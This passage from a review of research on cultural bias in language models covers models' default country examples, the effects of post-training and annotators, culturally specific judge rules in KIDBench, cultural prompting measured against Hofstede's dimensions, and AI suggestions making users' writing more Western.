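Fernandez de Landa and colleagues tested which countries models use as examples when told to choose the place themselves. They wrote 1,320 questions about culture, such as what values shape family life, and translated them into 24 languages, for a total of 31,680. The eight models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, Command R, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Magistral Small and Qwen3-Next-80B.

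About two-thirds of the answers concerned a country where the prompt's language is official. The share ranged from 31% in English to 83% in Assamese. Apart from those countries, the models mentioned Japan about 13,300 times, the United States 9,500 times and India 3,900 times. Five models mentioned Japan most often, two mentioned the United States most often, and Gemini mentioned both equally often.

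The amount of text in a language predicted how many different countries the models named in that language, with a rank correlation of 0.84. But it does not explain the preference for Japan. Japanese and Chinese have equal shares of Common Crawl, and Russian has a larger one. In English, the models mentioned Japan 2,893 times, China 367 times and Russia 57 times. What English-language authors write about Japan may matter more, but the study did not examine this.

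If models simply defaulted to a Western perspective, they would not favor Japan. But a model can mention Japan often without answering as Japanese people would. Models may favor Japan because it is a stock example of a country with a distinctive culture, which would fit the idea that they learn about some societies as examples of cultural difference.

### Where in training the preference appears

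The researchers also compared eight models before and after post-training, testing them all in English. The models were two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, three sizes of Qwen2.5, and Mistral-7B. The paper reports that post-training sharply increased references to both Japan and the United States, but its counts support this only for Japan. References to Japan rose in all eight models, while references to the United States rose in four and fell in four.

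The base models also left many more questions unanswered, so the raw counts are hard to compare. Per 100 answered questions, average mentions of Japan rose from 14 to 26, while those of the United States fell from 28 to 26 and those of India from 14 to 7.

After post-training, mentions of China rose in all three Qwen models, from 32 to 310 in the smallest, but fell in the other five. Alibaba, a Chinese company, develops Qwen, so post-training may add a developer's own slant as well as a shared one. The preference for harmony that Kan and colleagues found in Chinese models could also come partly from post-training.

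The OLMo models' developers release versions from several stages of training, so the stages can be compared. The base model first goes through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers, and then through further post-training. The table gives mentions per 100 answered questions, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model | Country | Base | After example answers | Finished |
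|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | Japan | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| | United States | 8 | 49 | 45 |
| OLMo-2-32B | Japan | 5 | 28 | 17 |
| | United States | 19 | 30 | 29 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Japan | 5 | 32 | 37 |
| | United States | 26 | 17 | 13 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Japan | 5 | 37 | 34 |
| | United States | 26 | 17 | 26 |

In every case, Japan's share rose most when the model was trained on example answers. This is good evidence that a cultural preference can arise, or at least become much stronger, after a model has learned from web text. The United States' share changed less consistently at this stage, rising in both OLMo 2 models but falling in both Olmo 3 models.

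The base models needed a different prompt, with worked examples, because they had not learned to follow instructions. To check whether this affected the results, the researchers gave the same kind of prompt to three finished OLMo models, whose preferences stayed largely the same. The researchers did not look for Japan in the example answers, so the exact cause is unknown. The test also records only which country a model chooses, not how it explains the people who live there.

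### Personas that models invent

Developers increasingly use models to write training examples, and those examples can reflect the preferences of the model that wrote them. Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) show how uneven these examples can be in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*. They had gpt-oss-20B, an open OpenAI model, write 93,312 personas. Each prompt specified ten values or attitudes, such as how religious, trusting and proud of their country the person was, and the model chose the person's name, age, job and country.

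It made 17.53% of the personas American and 0.23% Chinese, or about 76 Americans for every Chinese person. Poland came second with 8.65%, and India had 3.34%. Almost 99% of the personas were in their thirties or forties.

The study's design may account for part of this. The researchers used every possible combination of the ten attitudes once, including some that are rare in real life, so even a well-informed model would not have matched the makeup of the world's population. But that alone seems unlikely to explain why China came up so rarely.

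Japan accounted for less than 1% of the personas. This contrasts with the results for the culture questions, although the tasks and models differ. Models may favour Japan as an example of a culture and the United States as the home of an ordinary person.

If a developer trained a new model on conversations written with these personas, the model would learn from many American characters and hardly any Chinese ones. It would also learn which values the first model had linked to each country. If gpt-oss-20B had made only its most religious personas Pakistani, the conversations would include no secular Pakistanis. Greco and colleagues warn that the links between countries and values may come from the first model's original training, but they did not train another model on the personas to test whether it inherited those links.

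Synthetic text may also have benefits. In Kim and Baek's comparison, phi-3, a small model trained partly on such text, matched survey answers better than the larger Llama-3-8B. They guess that larger models wrote the text, combining knowledge of many cultures, but phi-3's developer had not disclosed the details. Synthetic text could bring a model closer to national averages while still reducing the range of people it describes.

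### Experiments that change the text

Most of the evidence connecting training text with cultural bias is correlational. Languages with more text also tend to have richer speakers and probably receive more attention from developers after the first stage of training. To separate these influences, researchers have to change only the text, which they rarely do because training a model is expensive.

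*MAPLE* (2026) describes one such experiment, in which researchers trained models of 500 million to 3 billion parameters from scratch on news articles. Some models' training text included each article's web address, country or continent, while other models were trained on the same kind of text without these labels. Models trained with the labels were better at changing their answers when the country in a question changed. The web address alone provided most of the benefit.

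This suggests that a model can use labels showing where a text comes from. Such labels might help it distinguish an Indian newspaper's account of family life from a foreign magazine's. But the test concerned local facts, not values or explanations, and the models were tiny by current standards.

*The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness* (2026) describes another controlled test. The researchers fine-tuned models on equally large sets of text with different linguistic features, then compared their scores on cultural benchmarks in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. This gives better evidence about cause than comparing finished models, but benchmark scores do not show whether a model explains people through stereotypes.

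*Rewriting History* (2025) describes a general method for editing training documents and retraining a model to find out what the edited passages taught it. Researchers could apply it by replacing outsiders' descriptions of Indian families with the same amount of writing by Indians about their own relatives. They could then ask the original and retrained models why an Indian couple quarrelled over a house, and count how often each model attributed the quarrel to Indian culture.

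## What annotators and human feedback contribute

The OLMo models' preference for Japan rose most when they were trained on example answers, so web text cannot be the only source of a model's cultural slant. People and automated judges decide which answers a model should imitate, and both can introduce cultural assumptions unintentionally. Tracing such an assumption requires knowing who the annotators were, which labels they could choose, how their disagreements were handled, and what they were instructed to look for.

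### Who does the rating

*NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) compared the labels in some existing datasets, and the output of models including GPT-4, with the judgments of 1,096 volunteers in 87 countries. The volunteers judged 600 items, either for how socially acceptable a behaviour was or for whether a statement was hate speech. Both the labels and the model output best matched the judgments of Western, white, college-educated and younger people. This is good evidence of a mismatch but not of its cause, because GPT-4 could have picked up the same leaning from web text.

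Annotators' nationality may matter less than their instructions. According to OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, the contractors who rated InstructGPT's answers came mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia. A contractor in Manila who follows an American company's guidelines may well choose the answer the company wants over the one she would prefer herself.

### What a "Chinese" answer is in the emotion data

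Kamruzzaman and colleagues used the International Survey on Emotion Antecedents and Reactions (ISEAR) as their human benchmark. The University of Geneva's *Research Material* dates the survey to the 1990s, but Scherer's *Profiles of Emotion-antecedent Appraisal* (1997) gives 1984 to 1992. The psychologist Klaus Scherer, who ran the project with Harald Wallbott, had almost no outside funding and relied on willing colleagues abroad. They recruited 2,921 students at universities in major cities of 37 countries. The students' average age was 21.8, and 43% of them studied psychology.

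The version researchers use to test models has 7,665 events from 16 countries. Kamruzzaman and colleagues report 3,000 respondents, about as many as in the whole 37-country project. If each student described one event for each of the seven emotions, 7,665 events would come from only 1,095 students, or about 68 per country.

A "Chinese" answer in these data is therefore an event described by a university student more than 30 years ago and later translated into English. The average respondent would now be about 56 to 64 years old. The Chinese students were all born before the economic reforms of 1978, so they are a poor guide to young people in China today. The project also collected data separately in mainland China and Hong Kong, so anyone using the label "China" needs to keep the two sets apart.

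The students did not choose the emotion labels either, because the questionnaire had a section for each of joy, fear, anger, sadness, disgust, shame and guilt, and asked for a recent event that had caused that emotion. Kamruzzaman and colleagues regard the close fit between events and labels as a strength, since no model has to pick from labels that do not suit the event. But this design also produces about as many shame events as joy events in every country, so the data cannot show whether Chinese students felt shame more often than American students.

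It also makes some reasonable answers count as wrong. A student who described a quarrel in the section on anger may also have felt ashamed, but a model that answers "shame" gets no credit. Scherer cites an experiment in which people read full descriptions of emotional events and identified the right emotion only 65% to 70% of the time. The events were different, but the result suggests that nobody should expect a model to score close to 100%.

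Seven labels are also too few to cover the emotions in these explanations. Of the three feelings that Llama attributed to the spouses in the quarrel over a new house, only shame is on ISEAR's list. Joy is the only positive emotion on the list, so the data cannot separate pride from closeness to others, and much of the theory about individualism and emotion depends on that distinction.

Scherer warned that students in big cities might be fairly Westernised, which would make cultural differences harder to find, and that the translated emotion words did not fully match. Mikula, Scherer and Athenstaedt (1998) used the same data in *The Role of Injustice in the Elicitation of Differential Emotional Reactions* to examine how people react to events they consider unfair. Perceived unfairness explained about 6% of the variation in how intense people's anger was. A country's region or individualism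 hardly affected such links, adding at most 1%. If culture makes so little difference in ISEAR, a model that ignores nationality may score almost as well as one that uses it correctly.

### How a split vote becomes a uniform answer

Developers usually use the ratings to train a reward model, a program that learns to predict which of two answers raters will prefer and scores answers accordingly. Training a language model on these scores can exaggerate a preference held by only a small majority of raters.

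Suppose 80 American and 20 Indian raters compare two answers to a woman whose parents dislike her fiancé. One answer advises her to decide for herself, and the other to talk to her parents first. In this invented example, 60% of the Americans and 30% of the Indians prefer "decide", which makes 54 of the 100 raters. The standard formulas are:

reward gap = ln(share preferring "decide" ÷ share preferring "talk")

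odds of "decide" after training = odds before × exp(reward gap ÷ β)

Here β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. The reward gap is ln(0.54 ÷ 0.46), or 0.16. If the model originally gave each answer half the time and β is 0.1, training raises the share of "decide" answers to 83%, well above the share of people who preferred this answer in either country. Real training often stops before this point, but it shifts the answers in the same direction.

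If all the raters were Indian, the model's advice would reverse, but it still wouldn't reflect the disagreement among raters. With 70% of them preferring "talk", the trained model would give that answer more than 99.9% of the time. A more diverse group of raters can therefore correct a Western default without restoring the lost variation in the model's answers.

Annotators disagree a lot, even within one country. For *CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026), 60 paid annotators, five in each of 12 countries, read short dialogues and judged whether an AI had shown faults such as implicit stereotyping or political bias. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, agreement was 0.54 among the Nigerians, 0.36 among the Americans, 0.13 among the Indians and 0.10 among the French. The researchers still treated each country's majority label as correct.

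Five people are too few to show reliably what most people in a country think. If 60% of a country's population would answer "yes" and 40% "no", a random panel of five would have a majority for "no" 32% of the time. The dialogues also differed between countries, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written a local version of each one. The Pakistani, Filipino and Nigerian panels were stricter about stereotyping than the other nine, but the reason could have been either the annotators' views or the dialogues they read. The Indian panel was among the more lenient, as were the American and British panels, so the difference did not match the division between individualist and collectivist countries.

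### A rule about Chinese parents

Sometimes the instructions for scoring answers contain the cultural assumption. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) introduced KIDBench, a test of how safely models answer children aged 7 to 11. The researchers tested 13 models, including GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the answers. For children in China, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, it also received a list of rules about the child's country.

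The Chinese list describes filial piety as important. For family conflicts, its rules require the judge to "penalize responses that coach the child to defy or directly confront parents" and to prefer ways of seeking help that save face. The lists for India and Nigeria have similar rules about elders.

Arif and colleagues argue that protection from harm should be the same everywhere, but that good advice depends on who looks after a child and where the child can get help. They compiled their cultural rules from public sources such as the Cultural Atlas, UNICEF and the Pew Research Center, and checked that none overrode basic safety. The Chinese list places limits on deference. If a child mentions self-harm, for example, the response should not rely only on "tell your parents", since parents may mistake the symptoms for laziness.

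Several of the rules are useful. A Chinese child in danger needs a Chinese hotline, not 911, and may well live with grandparents who can help. Someone can check these rules because they concern services and households. The rule about defiance is different because it concerns how a child ought to behave towards her parents, and the judge knows nothing about those parents except their country. If a girl in Chengdu asked how to tell her father that she hates the piano, the answer "tell him plainly that you want to stop" could lose points even if her father had always encouraged her to be frank.

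The rule may also be less specific to China than it looks, since most adults in any country would probably not want a chatbot to coach an eight-year-old to defy her parents. KIDBench has no list for a Western country, so its design repeats a pattern from models' explanations, in which only some families are described as having a culture. Its Nigerian list first warns against assuming that all Nigerians share a religion, but then suggests inferring a child's likely religion from names such as Aisha or Chioma. This is more precise than a national rule, but it still relies on assumptions about a group rather than information about the child.

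### From the rule to a trained model

Arif and colleagues also used their judge to train a model, so the rules can be traced from the instructions into a model's behaviour. Six models wrote answers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro criticised them, and the models revised them. The researchers trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B on the 22,097 answers with perfect scores for child safety, then trained it further with rewards from a smaller model that had learned to imitate DeepSeek's scores. They say this training optimised the finished model, KIDLlama, for the country rules.

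Three annotators from each country then compared 50 of KIDLlama's answers with answers from Qwen-3.6-27B, without knowing which model had written each answer. The table shows their combined preferences as percentages and how often two annotators made the same choice.

| Country | KIDLlama | Qwen | No preference | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 68.7 | 24.7 | 6.7 | 0.60 |
| China | 64.0 | 20.7 | 15.3 | 0.62 |
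| India | 58.0 | 19.3 | 22.7 | 0.48 |
| Nigeria | 42.7 | 28.0 | 29.3 | 0.33 |

The annotators clearly preferred KIDLlama overall, but they had used the same cultural guidelines to make their choices. The result therefore shows that people could recognise answers that followed the rules, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they would have written such rules themselves. Arif and colleagues do not claim to have validated each rule. In Nigeria, agreement was roughly at chance level. One annotator there had no preference in 64% of cases, and another in only 4%.

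### A quarrel with two incompatible norms

A model can also write the cultural norms. In *LLM-Human Pipeline for Cultural Grounding of Conversations*, Pujari and Goldwasser (2024) prompted GPT-3.5 to list the Chinese norms that applied to each of about 23,000 Chinese conversations, along with any violations. Roughly 70% of the conversations came from television shows.

In one conversation, a mother insults her son's female classmate and suggests the girl has bewitched him. The father defends the son, who asks his parents to trust his judgment. GPT-3.5 listed obedience to parents as a Chinese norm, then labeled the mother's behavior a violation of another Chinese norm, "respecting children's autonomy and choices in relationships". The same answer therefore presented both the stereotype of the obedient Chinese child and an individualist standard that critics call Western as Chinese culture.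 The prompt encouraged this by asking only for cultural norms, though a reader could just as easily conclude that the mother was rude or disliked the girl.

Pujari and Goldwasser used a model to generate the descriptions because collecting so many from people would have cost too much, and they acknowledge that the results may contain stereotypes. Three graduate students who grew up in mainland China helped group the descriptions into 35 broader norms. Native annotators later checked a sample and found that 19% of the descriptions were irrelevant to their conversations, compared with 11.6% after several copies of GPT-4o-mini filtered the data. The yes-or-no labels for whether someone had violated a norm were right only 60.3% of the time before filtering and 66.1% afterwards.

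Automated checking can also approve errors it should catch. In another printed example, a man and his pregnant wife discuss when to go to the hospital. A GPT model marked respect for elders as relevant because talking about a birth "inherently involves respect for family roles", and the check rated this as accurate even though no elder appears in the conversation. Llama's explanation of the Chinese couple's quarrel contained the same mistake.

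Adding the cultural descriptions raised Llama-3.1-8B's score for recognising emotions in Chinese television dialogue from 24.7 to 29.8 out of 100. But the added text also included a summary of the conversation and facts about the speakers, which may account for some or all of the gain. The higher score therefore does not show that the norms were true.

### Model judges and culture

Ayad and colleagues tested whether Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.1 could replace human judges. Claude Opus 4.5 agreed best with the countries' majority labels, scoring 0.633 on a similar scale from chance to perfect agreement. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.631 and chose the majority label 67.7% of the time. All four models agreed with people most in the countries where people agreed most with one another, so some of the models' apparent errors reflect disagreement among the annotators.

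The researchers conclude that model judges flatten cultural differences by falling back on a typical view, but they give no figure for this. Their most striking result is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8.78 out of 10 for political bias in conversations with no stated culture and averaged 2.72 in conversations set in the 12 countries. Gemini 3 Flash judged both sets, so the 6.06-point difference comes from changing the conversations and doesn't measure flattening by the judge. To test whether a judge ignores culture, the researchers would have to give it the same conversation with and without information about the country and compare both scores with scores given by local people.

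In the same experiment, naming a country raised GPT-4o's average score for implicit stereotyping from 2.89 to 5.45, Claude Haiku 4.5's from 1.11 to 2.14, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 1.33 to 2.14. For the other ten models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V3 and R1, and two versions of Kimi K2), the change was too small or uncertain to interpret. Each score without a country is based on only nine conversations. Still, the result suggests that a safety test that never mentions a country can miss stereotypes that appear when one is named.

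### What instruction tuning changes

Ramezani and Xu (2025), in *The discordance between embedded ethics and cultural inference in large language models*, looked inside models for a conflict between making moral judgments and inferring what people in a given culture consider acceptable. A model that represents arranged marriage as wrong, for example, might underestimate how many people elsewhere accept it.

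Researchers used standard ethics tests to find a small set of directions in each model's internal numbers that separate right from wrong, then examined how the model represented cultural norms along those directions. Across 12 models and two cultural benchmarks covering 75 countries, these representations were significantly correlated with the models' errors on culturally distinctive scenarios. When the researchers made the norms align more closely with a model's ethics, its answers about culture improved, which is better evidence of a causal link than the correlation alone.

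The conflict tended to be worse in models that had been through instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. This fits the idea that developers give models a single moral outlook, which then interferes with their picture of other societies, especially non-Western and low-income ones. But the comparison does not show whose outlook it is, because instruction tuning changes many things at once. The same result could come from American raters, from Filipino raters following American guidelines, or from example answers that another model wrote.

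Leading developers publish little about who currently rates their models or what guidelines the raters follow, so the claim that Western raters cause the bias is mostly inferred from the models' output. Developers could test it by having Indian and American raters judge the same answers under the same instructions, training one model on each set of ratings, and repeating the experiment with different instructions. Where automated judges have replaced human raters, as in KIDLlama's training, the people who write the judges' rules may matter more than any annotator.

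## Whether models should adapt to a user's country

Suppose a woman in Lagos tells a chatbot that she is about to marry and asks whether she should keep her job afterwards. The model could give her the advice it would give anyone, or it could fit the advice to what Nigerians tend to think. Models already adapt to some extent. In Jeripity Venkata's advice audit, adding "I am from Nigeria" made the answers about 0.4 points more collectivist on a five-point scale. Critics disagree about whether developers should encourage this adaptation.

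### The case for local values

Supporters of adaptation assume that spouses can owe each other different things in different societies without either society being mistaken. They also point out that the woman will have to live with her choice among a husband, in-laws and neighbours who mostly hold local values. If the model's default values come from another society, its advice brings foreign values into her marriage, and a popular model does this to many people at once. Supporters conclude that the model should advise her roughly as Nigerians would.

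The premises are a reason to take her surroundings seriously, but the last step is weak because a national average may describe neither her family nor her. Many married women in Lagos work, so "keep your job" is hardly foreign advice there. She may also be less attached to the custom than most people, since someone who fully accepted it would have little reason to ask.

People also seem to find their own country's customs more debatable than outsiders do. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States about situations in which a local custom conflicted with someone's preference. Participants agreed with one another least about situations in their own country. Many of the situations concerned etiquette, such as whether to start eating before the host, so the result may not apply to customs about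 marriage.

### The case against national averages

The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. A country's average says little about what any one of its citizens wants.
2. Customs about wives' work give some people power over others, and the opinions of the powerful count towards the average.
3. An adviser should serve the person who asks.

To illustrate the second premise, suppose 70% of men and 40% of women in a survey say a wife should stop working if her husband wants her to. With equal numbers of men and women, 55% of the population agrees. A model that followed the national majority would tell the woman to give up her job, although most women in her country disagree.

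The best objection to ignoring a user's country is that the model then falls back on a default that may fit some other country better, so the advice still isn't personal. *The Culture Within* (2026) tested Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on documented behaviour from many countries. When the prompt gave no cultural information, the models' free-text answers matched that behaviour 21.8 to 26.3 percentage points more often for Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States than for other countries. Ignoring the country could also hurt the user. If a woman in Nigeria is deciding whether to work and her husband's family might cut her off for it, she needs to think about that before she decides, and a model that didn't take Nigeria into account might not mention it.

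Both sides could accept a model that adapts its facts to a country but not its recommendations. The woman would get Nigerian law, local childcare options and a realistic account of how relatives might react, but no recommendation based on what most Nigerians prefer. The line between facts and recommendations is not always clear, because choosing which risks to mention favours one decision over another. Models also struggle with adaptation that nobody disputes. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) tested units of measurement, which are more standard within a country than customs are. A model could identify a user's background and recall the local units but still fail to use them in its answer.

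### When custom and preference conflict

Borah and colleagues say a model can "over-culturalize" by enforcing a general custom on someone who differs from it, or "over-personalize" by treating a stated preference as sufficient and overlooking the local context. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-4B, OLMo-2-7B, Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-7B and GPT-5.4-mini for both errors by making each model choose between the custom and the preference.

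Mistral nearly always chose the custom, even when both people in the situation preferred to ignore it. Llama allowed personal preferences most often, followed by GPT-5.4-mini. On average, the models allowed personal preferences more often in Western and Latin American settings than in South Asian, East Asian and Middle Eastern ones.

The human participants' choices also depended more on the country in the situation than on anything else the researchers measured, so this apparent double standard is not unique to the models. A fairer test compares how often models and people enforced custom. On the questions that both answered, Qwen, GPT-5.4-mini and Llama enforced it more often than people did, while OLMo favoured personal preference too often. The questions offered no compromise, so these results may exaggerate how rigid the models would be in conversation. GPT-4o also wrote the preferences,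 and real people might have had stronger reasons for theirs.

### Asking the user

A model could avoid much of this guesswork by asking the woman what she wants, whether her husband objects and what would happen if she refused him. If it then used her answers, it would not have to rely on an average for her country or for America. But she might not want to describe her marriage to a chatbot, and if she has absorbed her family's expectations, her stated wishes may partly reflect the pressure she is under.

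*CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest test of that last condition. It used 60 simulated users from Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese backgrounds, each of whom followed some of their culture's customs and avoided others. The models answered 52 health questions for each user in three versions: with no background, with 18 earlier conversations that revealed the user's habits, and with a list of the customs the user followed or avoided. The table shows the percentage of each kind of preference that the answers accommodated.

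| Model | Customs followed: no background | Conversations | List | Customs avoided: no background | Conversations | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 22.2 | 47.3 | 51.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.1 | 4.9 | 26.7 | 38.2 | 45.3 | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 23.7 | 38.2 | 46.0 | 27.7 |
| Llama 90B | 1.8 | 2.6 | 14.5 | 39.7 | 37.9 | 25.5 |

A fifth model, Qwen-3.5-397B, often failed to finish its answers when it had extra context.

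The researchers describe the higher scores for avoided customs as resistance to stereotypes. But GPT-5.2 scored 47.3% for users it knew nothing about, so most of that apparent resistance comes from leaving culture out by default. The list made every model in the table better at accommodating customs that users followed. But DeepSeek-R1 and Llama were worse at respecting users' avoidance of customs with the list than with no background at all. Perhaps those models applied customs from the list indiscriminately, or could not fit so many instructions into one answer.

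The scores may be low partly because the test was demanding. GPT-5.2 wrote the checklists and graded the answers, and its grades matched those of two human annotators in only 64% and 62% of cases. Even so, a model that accommodates about a quarter of the customs it knows a user follows would probably fail to use many of the answers it got by asking.

*The Culture Within* is more encouraging. Stating a relevant value along with the country made the models' answers match documented behaviour 8.4 to 13.0 points more often than naming the country alone. But when a prompt stated a norm that contradicted the documented one, models were somewhat more likely to stick to the documented behaviour for countries they had learned more about. If a woman's family differs from the national pattern, such a model might therefore still answer according to that pattern after she explains the difference.

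Neither study let the model ask questions. *Is That Clear?* (2026) tested clarifying questions with human users, in scenarios such as choosing a smart lock. No study seems to have compared the advice models give on a family dilemma with and without such questions.

### Telling a model to answer as a member of a culture

Developers have a cheaper option, known as cultural prompting, which is to name a country in the model's standing instructions. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, tested it on eight models with Hofstede's current survey. They used instructions such as "You are an average person from China answering a survey question", and collected 50 completed surveys for each model and country. Their measure adds up the errors on Hofstede's six dimensions:

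distance = sum of |model's score − country's published score|

When no country was named, five of the eight models gave answers closest to the published scores of the United States. For seven models, naming a country reduced the total distance from six countries' scores. DeepSeek-V3.1's total fell by 24%, while Llama 3.1's rose by 38%. (The paper gives 31% and 27% because it divides the change by the new total instead of the old one.) Even when told to answer as French people, all eight models were closer to the United States' scores than to France's.

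The distances have a flaw that matters for judging exaggeration. The formula for individualism is:

individualism = 35 × (security − home time) + 35 × (respected job − interesting work) + constant

Each term is an average rating of how important that feature of a job is, from 1 (utmost importance) to 5 (little or none). Luther and Brown chose the constant so that the midpoint between the highest and lowest scores in their study was 50, so one model with an extremely high or low score can change every other model's distance from China. The constant cancels out, however, when one country's score is subtracted from another's. The last three columns of the table show exaggeration ratios for individualism, calculated from these differences and the published gaps between the United States and China (71 points), India (43) and Japan (45).

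| Model | Distance from China, no country named | Distance from China, told to be Chinese | US–China ratio | US–India ratio | US–Japan ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 237 | 181 | 1.25 | 1.84 | 2.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 258 | 180 | 0.88 | 1.47 | 1.23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 314 | 189 | 0.83 | 1.16 | 1.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 223 | 185 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 145 | 170 | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
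| GPT-4 | 121 | 175 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 161 | 135 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Mistral Large | 218 | 171 | −0.04 | −0.33 | −0.20 |

The same instruction led GPT-5 to exaggerate all three contrasts, while four models shrank them and Mistral reversed them. GPT-5 even made Japan slightly more collectivist than China. Its gap of 92 points between the United States and Japan is about twice the gap in Hofstede's older scores, and the later revision puts the two countries almost level. Cultural prompting therefore reduced GPT-5's distance from China but made its contrast between East and West cruder. JEV's uneven errors for Saudi Arabia also suggest that a persona can move a model in the right direction by the wrong amount.

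Luther and Brown set the temperature to its maximum to get varied answers, but they report only averages, so their study cannot show whether cultural prompting also makes the people of a country look more alike. Borah and colleagues instead compared models with the shares of people who chose each option. Telling the models a participant's country, age and gender brought OLMo and Qwen closer to those shares but moved DeepSeek further away, raising its average error from 9.2 to 12.8 percentage points.

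### Changing the language of the prompt

*DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), by the same two researchers, compared cultural prompting with changing the language. They gave Hofstede's survey to DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-4, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 in English and in simplified Chinese, 20 times for each combination of language and instruction. The table shows the models' combined distance from China.

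| Prompt | Total distance from China | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| English, no country | 1,350 | |
| Chinese, no country | 1,145 | 15% |
| Chinese, told to be Chinese | 1,059 | 22% |
| English, told to be Chinese | 948 | 30% |

Prompting in Chinese helped about half as much as naming China in an English prompt, and doing both helped less than naming China in English. Only GPT-4.1 came close to China's published scores, and it did so when prompted in Chinese with no country named. Neither DeepSeek model came close with any combination of language and country, although a Chinese company built both.

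None of the six models exaggerated the contrast in individualism when only the language changed. If the English answers are taken to represent Americans and the Chinese answers Chinese people, the exaggeration ratios range from −0.47 for GPT-4o to 0.57 for DeepSeek-V3.1. GPT-5 scored 85 in English and 81.5 in Chinese, so a Chinese user who named no country would have got nearly the same answer as an American. The researchers again do not report how much the answers varied.

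A model can also come closer to a country's overall profile and still do poorly on individualism. Luther and Brown count GPT-4o as adaptable because it came fairly close to both countries' profiles when given English instructions naming each country. But its individualism scores for the two countries differed by less than nine points, an exaggeration ratio of 0.12.

Haslett and colleagues give another reason to doubt that models express the values of a language's speakers when they use that language. They review an earlier study in which models rated moral purity higher in English and French than in Chinese and Japanese, although low purity ratings usually indicate a Western lean. A user's language also may not reveal their country, since a woman in Lagos may well write in English.

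Extra training in a language does not necessarily change a model's values either. Nguyen and Ahmad found that AceGPT-7B, which was further trained on Arabic text, showed no shift towards Arab values on their survey map. However, the model refused one of the ten questions, and they tested it only in English.

### Training on survey answers

Fine-tuning changes the numbers inside a model, not just its instructions. Czolgowski and Iyasele fine-tuned Bielik-11B and Qwen3-4B, two of the models they had tested with 63 personas. For each model, they chose the five personas it matched worst, all American for Bielik and all Chinese for Qwen. They then trained each model on about 1,000 to 1,200 examples, drawn from the most common answers that people fitting those personas had given to other World Values Survey questions. They left religion out of the training data and again tested the models on how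 important God was in the persona's life.

The Wasserstein distance between Bielik's answers and people's, as a share of the maximum, fell for all five American personas, by an average of 16.8%. For men aged 30 to 49, the persona for which Bielik had so often answered 5, the distance fell from 0.365 to 0.289. The gain therefore carried over to a question on a new subject. But that was the only question tested, so we don't know whether Bielik also became better at predicting what Americans think about family.

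The gain carried over poorly to other people. Of the 12 American personas outside the training set, the match improved for six and got worse for six. The distance shrank by 10% for Slovak personas but grew by 50% for Chinese ones. Before training, Bielik's five worst matches were all American, and afterwards they were all older Chinese people. Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude that Bielik had learned to give higher answers for everyone, which suits religious countries but misrepresents a largely secular one like China.

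Both models ended up further from Chinese respondents after the training. Qwen's distance grew by an average of 14% for the five Chinese personas the training was meant to help and by 28% for the other Chinese personas, while its results for American personas improved. So this study offers no evidence that fine-tuning on surveys reduces a Western default.

It also leaves open whether fine-tuning restores lost variation. Training on each group's most common answer gives a model no examples of disagreement within the group, and the average distance between the model's answers and people's answers can shrink even if the model's answers stay uniform. Suppose four people answer 4, 6, 8 and 10. A model that always answers 5 is off by 2.5 points on average, and one that always answers 7 is off by 2, although its answers are just as uniform. Czolgowski and Iyasele did not report the spread of answers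 separately, or whether the gaps between countries became too large.

### Effects on the people who use models

This matters more if models change what people write, believe or do. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment with 60 Indians and 58 Americans. Participants wrote in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and drafted an email asking their boss for leave. About half saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. Pizza, sushi and Christmas were among the most common suggestions.

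With the suggestions, Indians' writing became more like Americans'. Their choice of topics changed, and some also described their own food and festivals the way an outsider might. The suggestions supplied 53% of the text in Indians' essays and 42% in Americans'. Both groups wrote faster, but Indians gained less speed from each suggestion they accepted.

This is direct evidence that a model can make people's writing more Western. It is less clear that the model changed their values, because someone who accepts a suggested phrase to finish a paid task may not believe it. The Indian participants were mostly graduates who used an international online work platform. When their opening words gave an Indian context, GPT-4o adapted, which suggests that some of the effect comes from the model having too little context.

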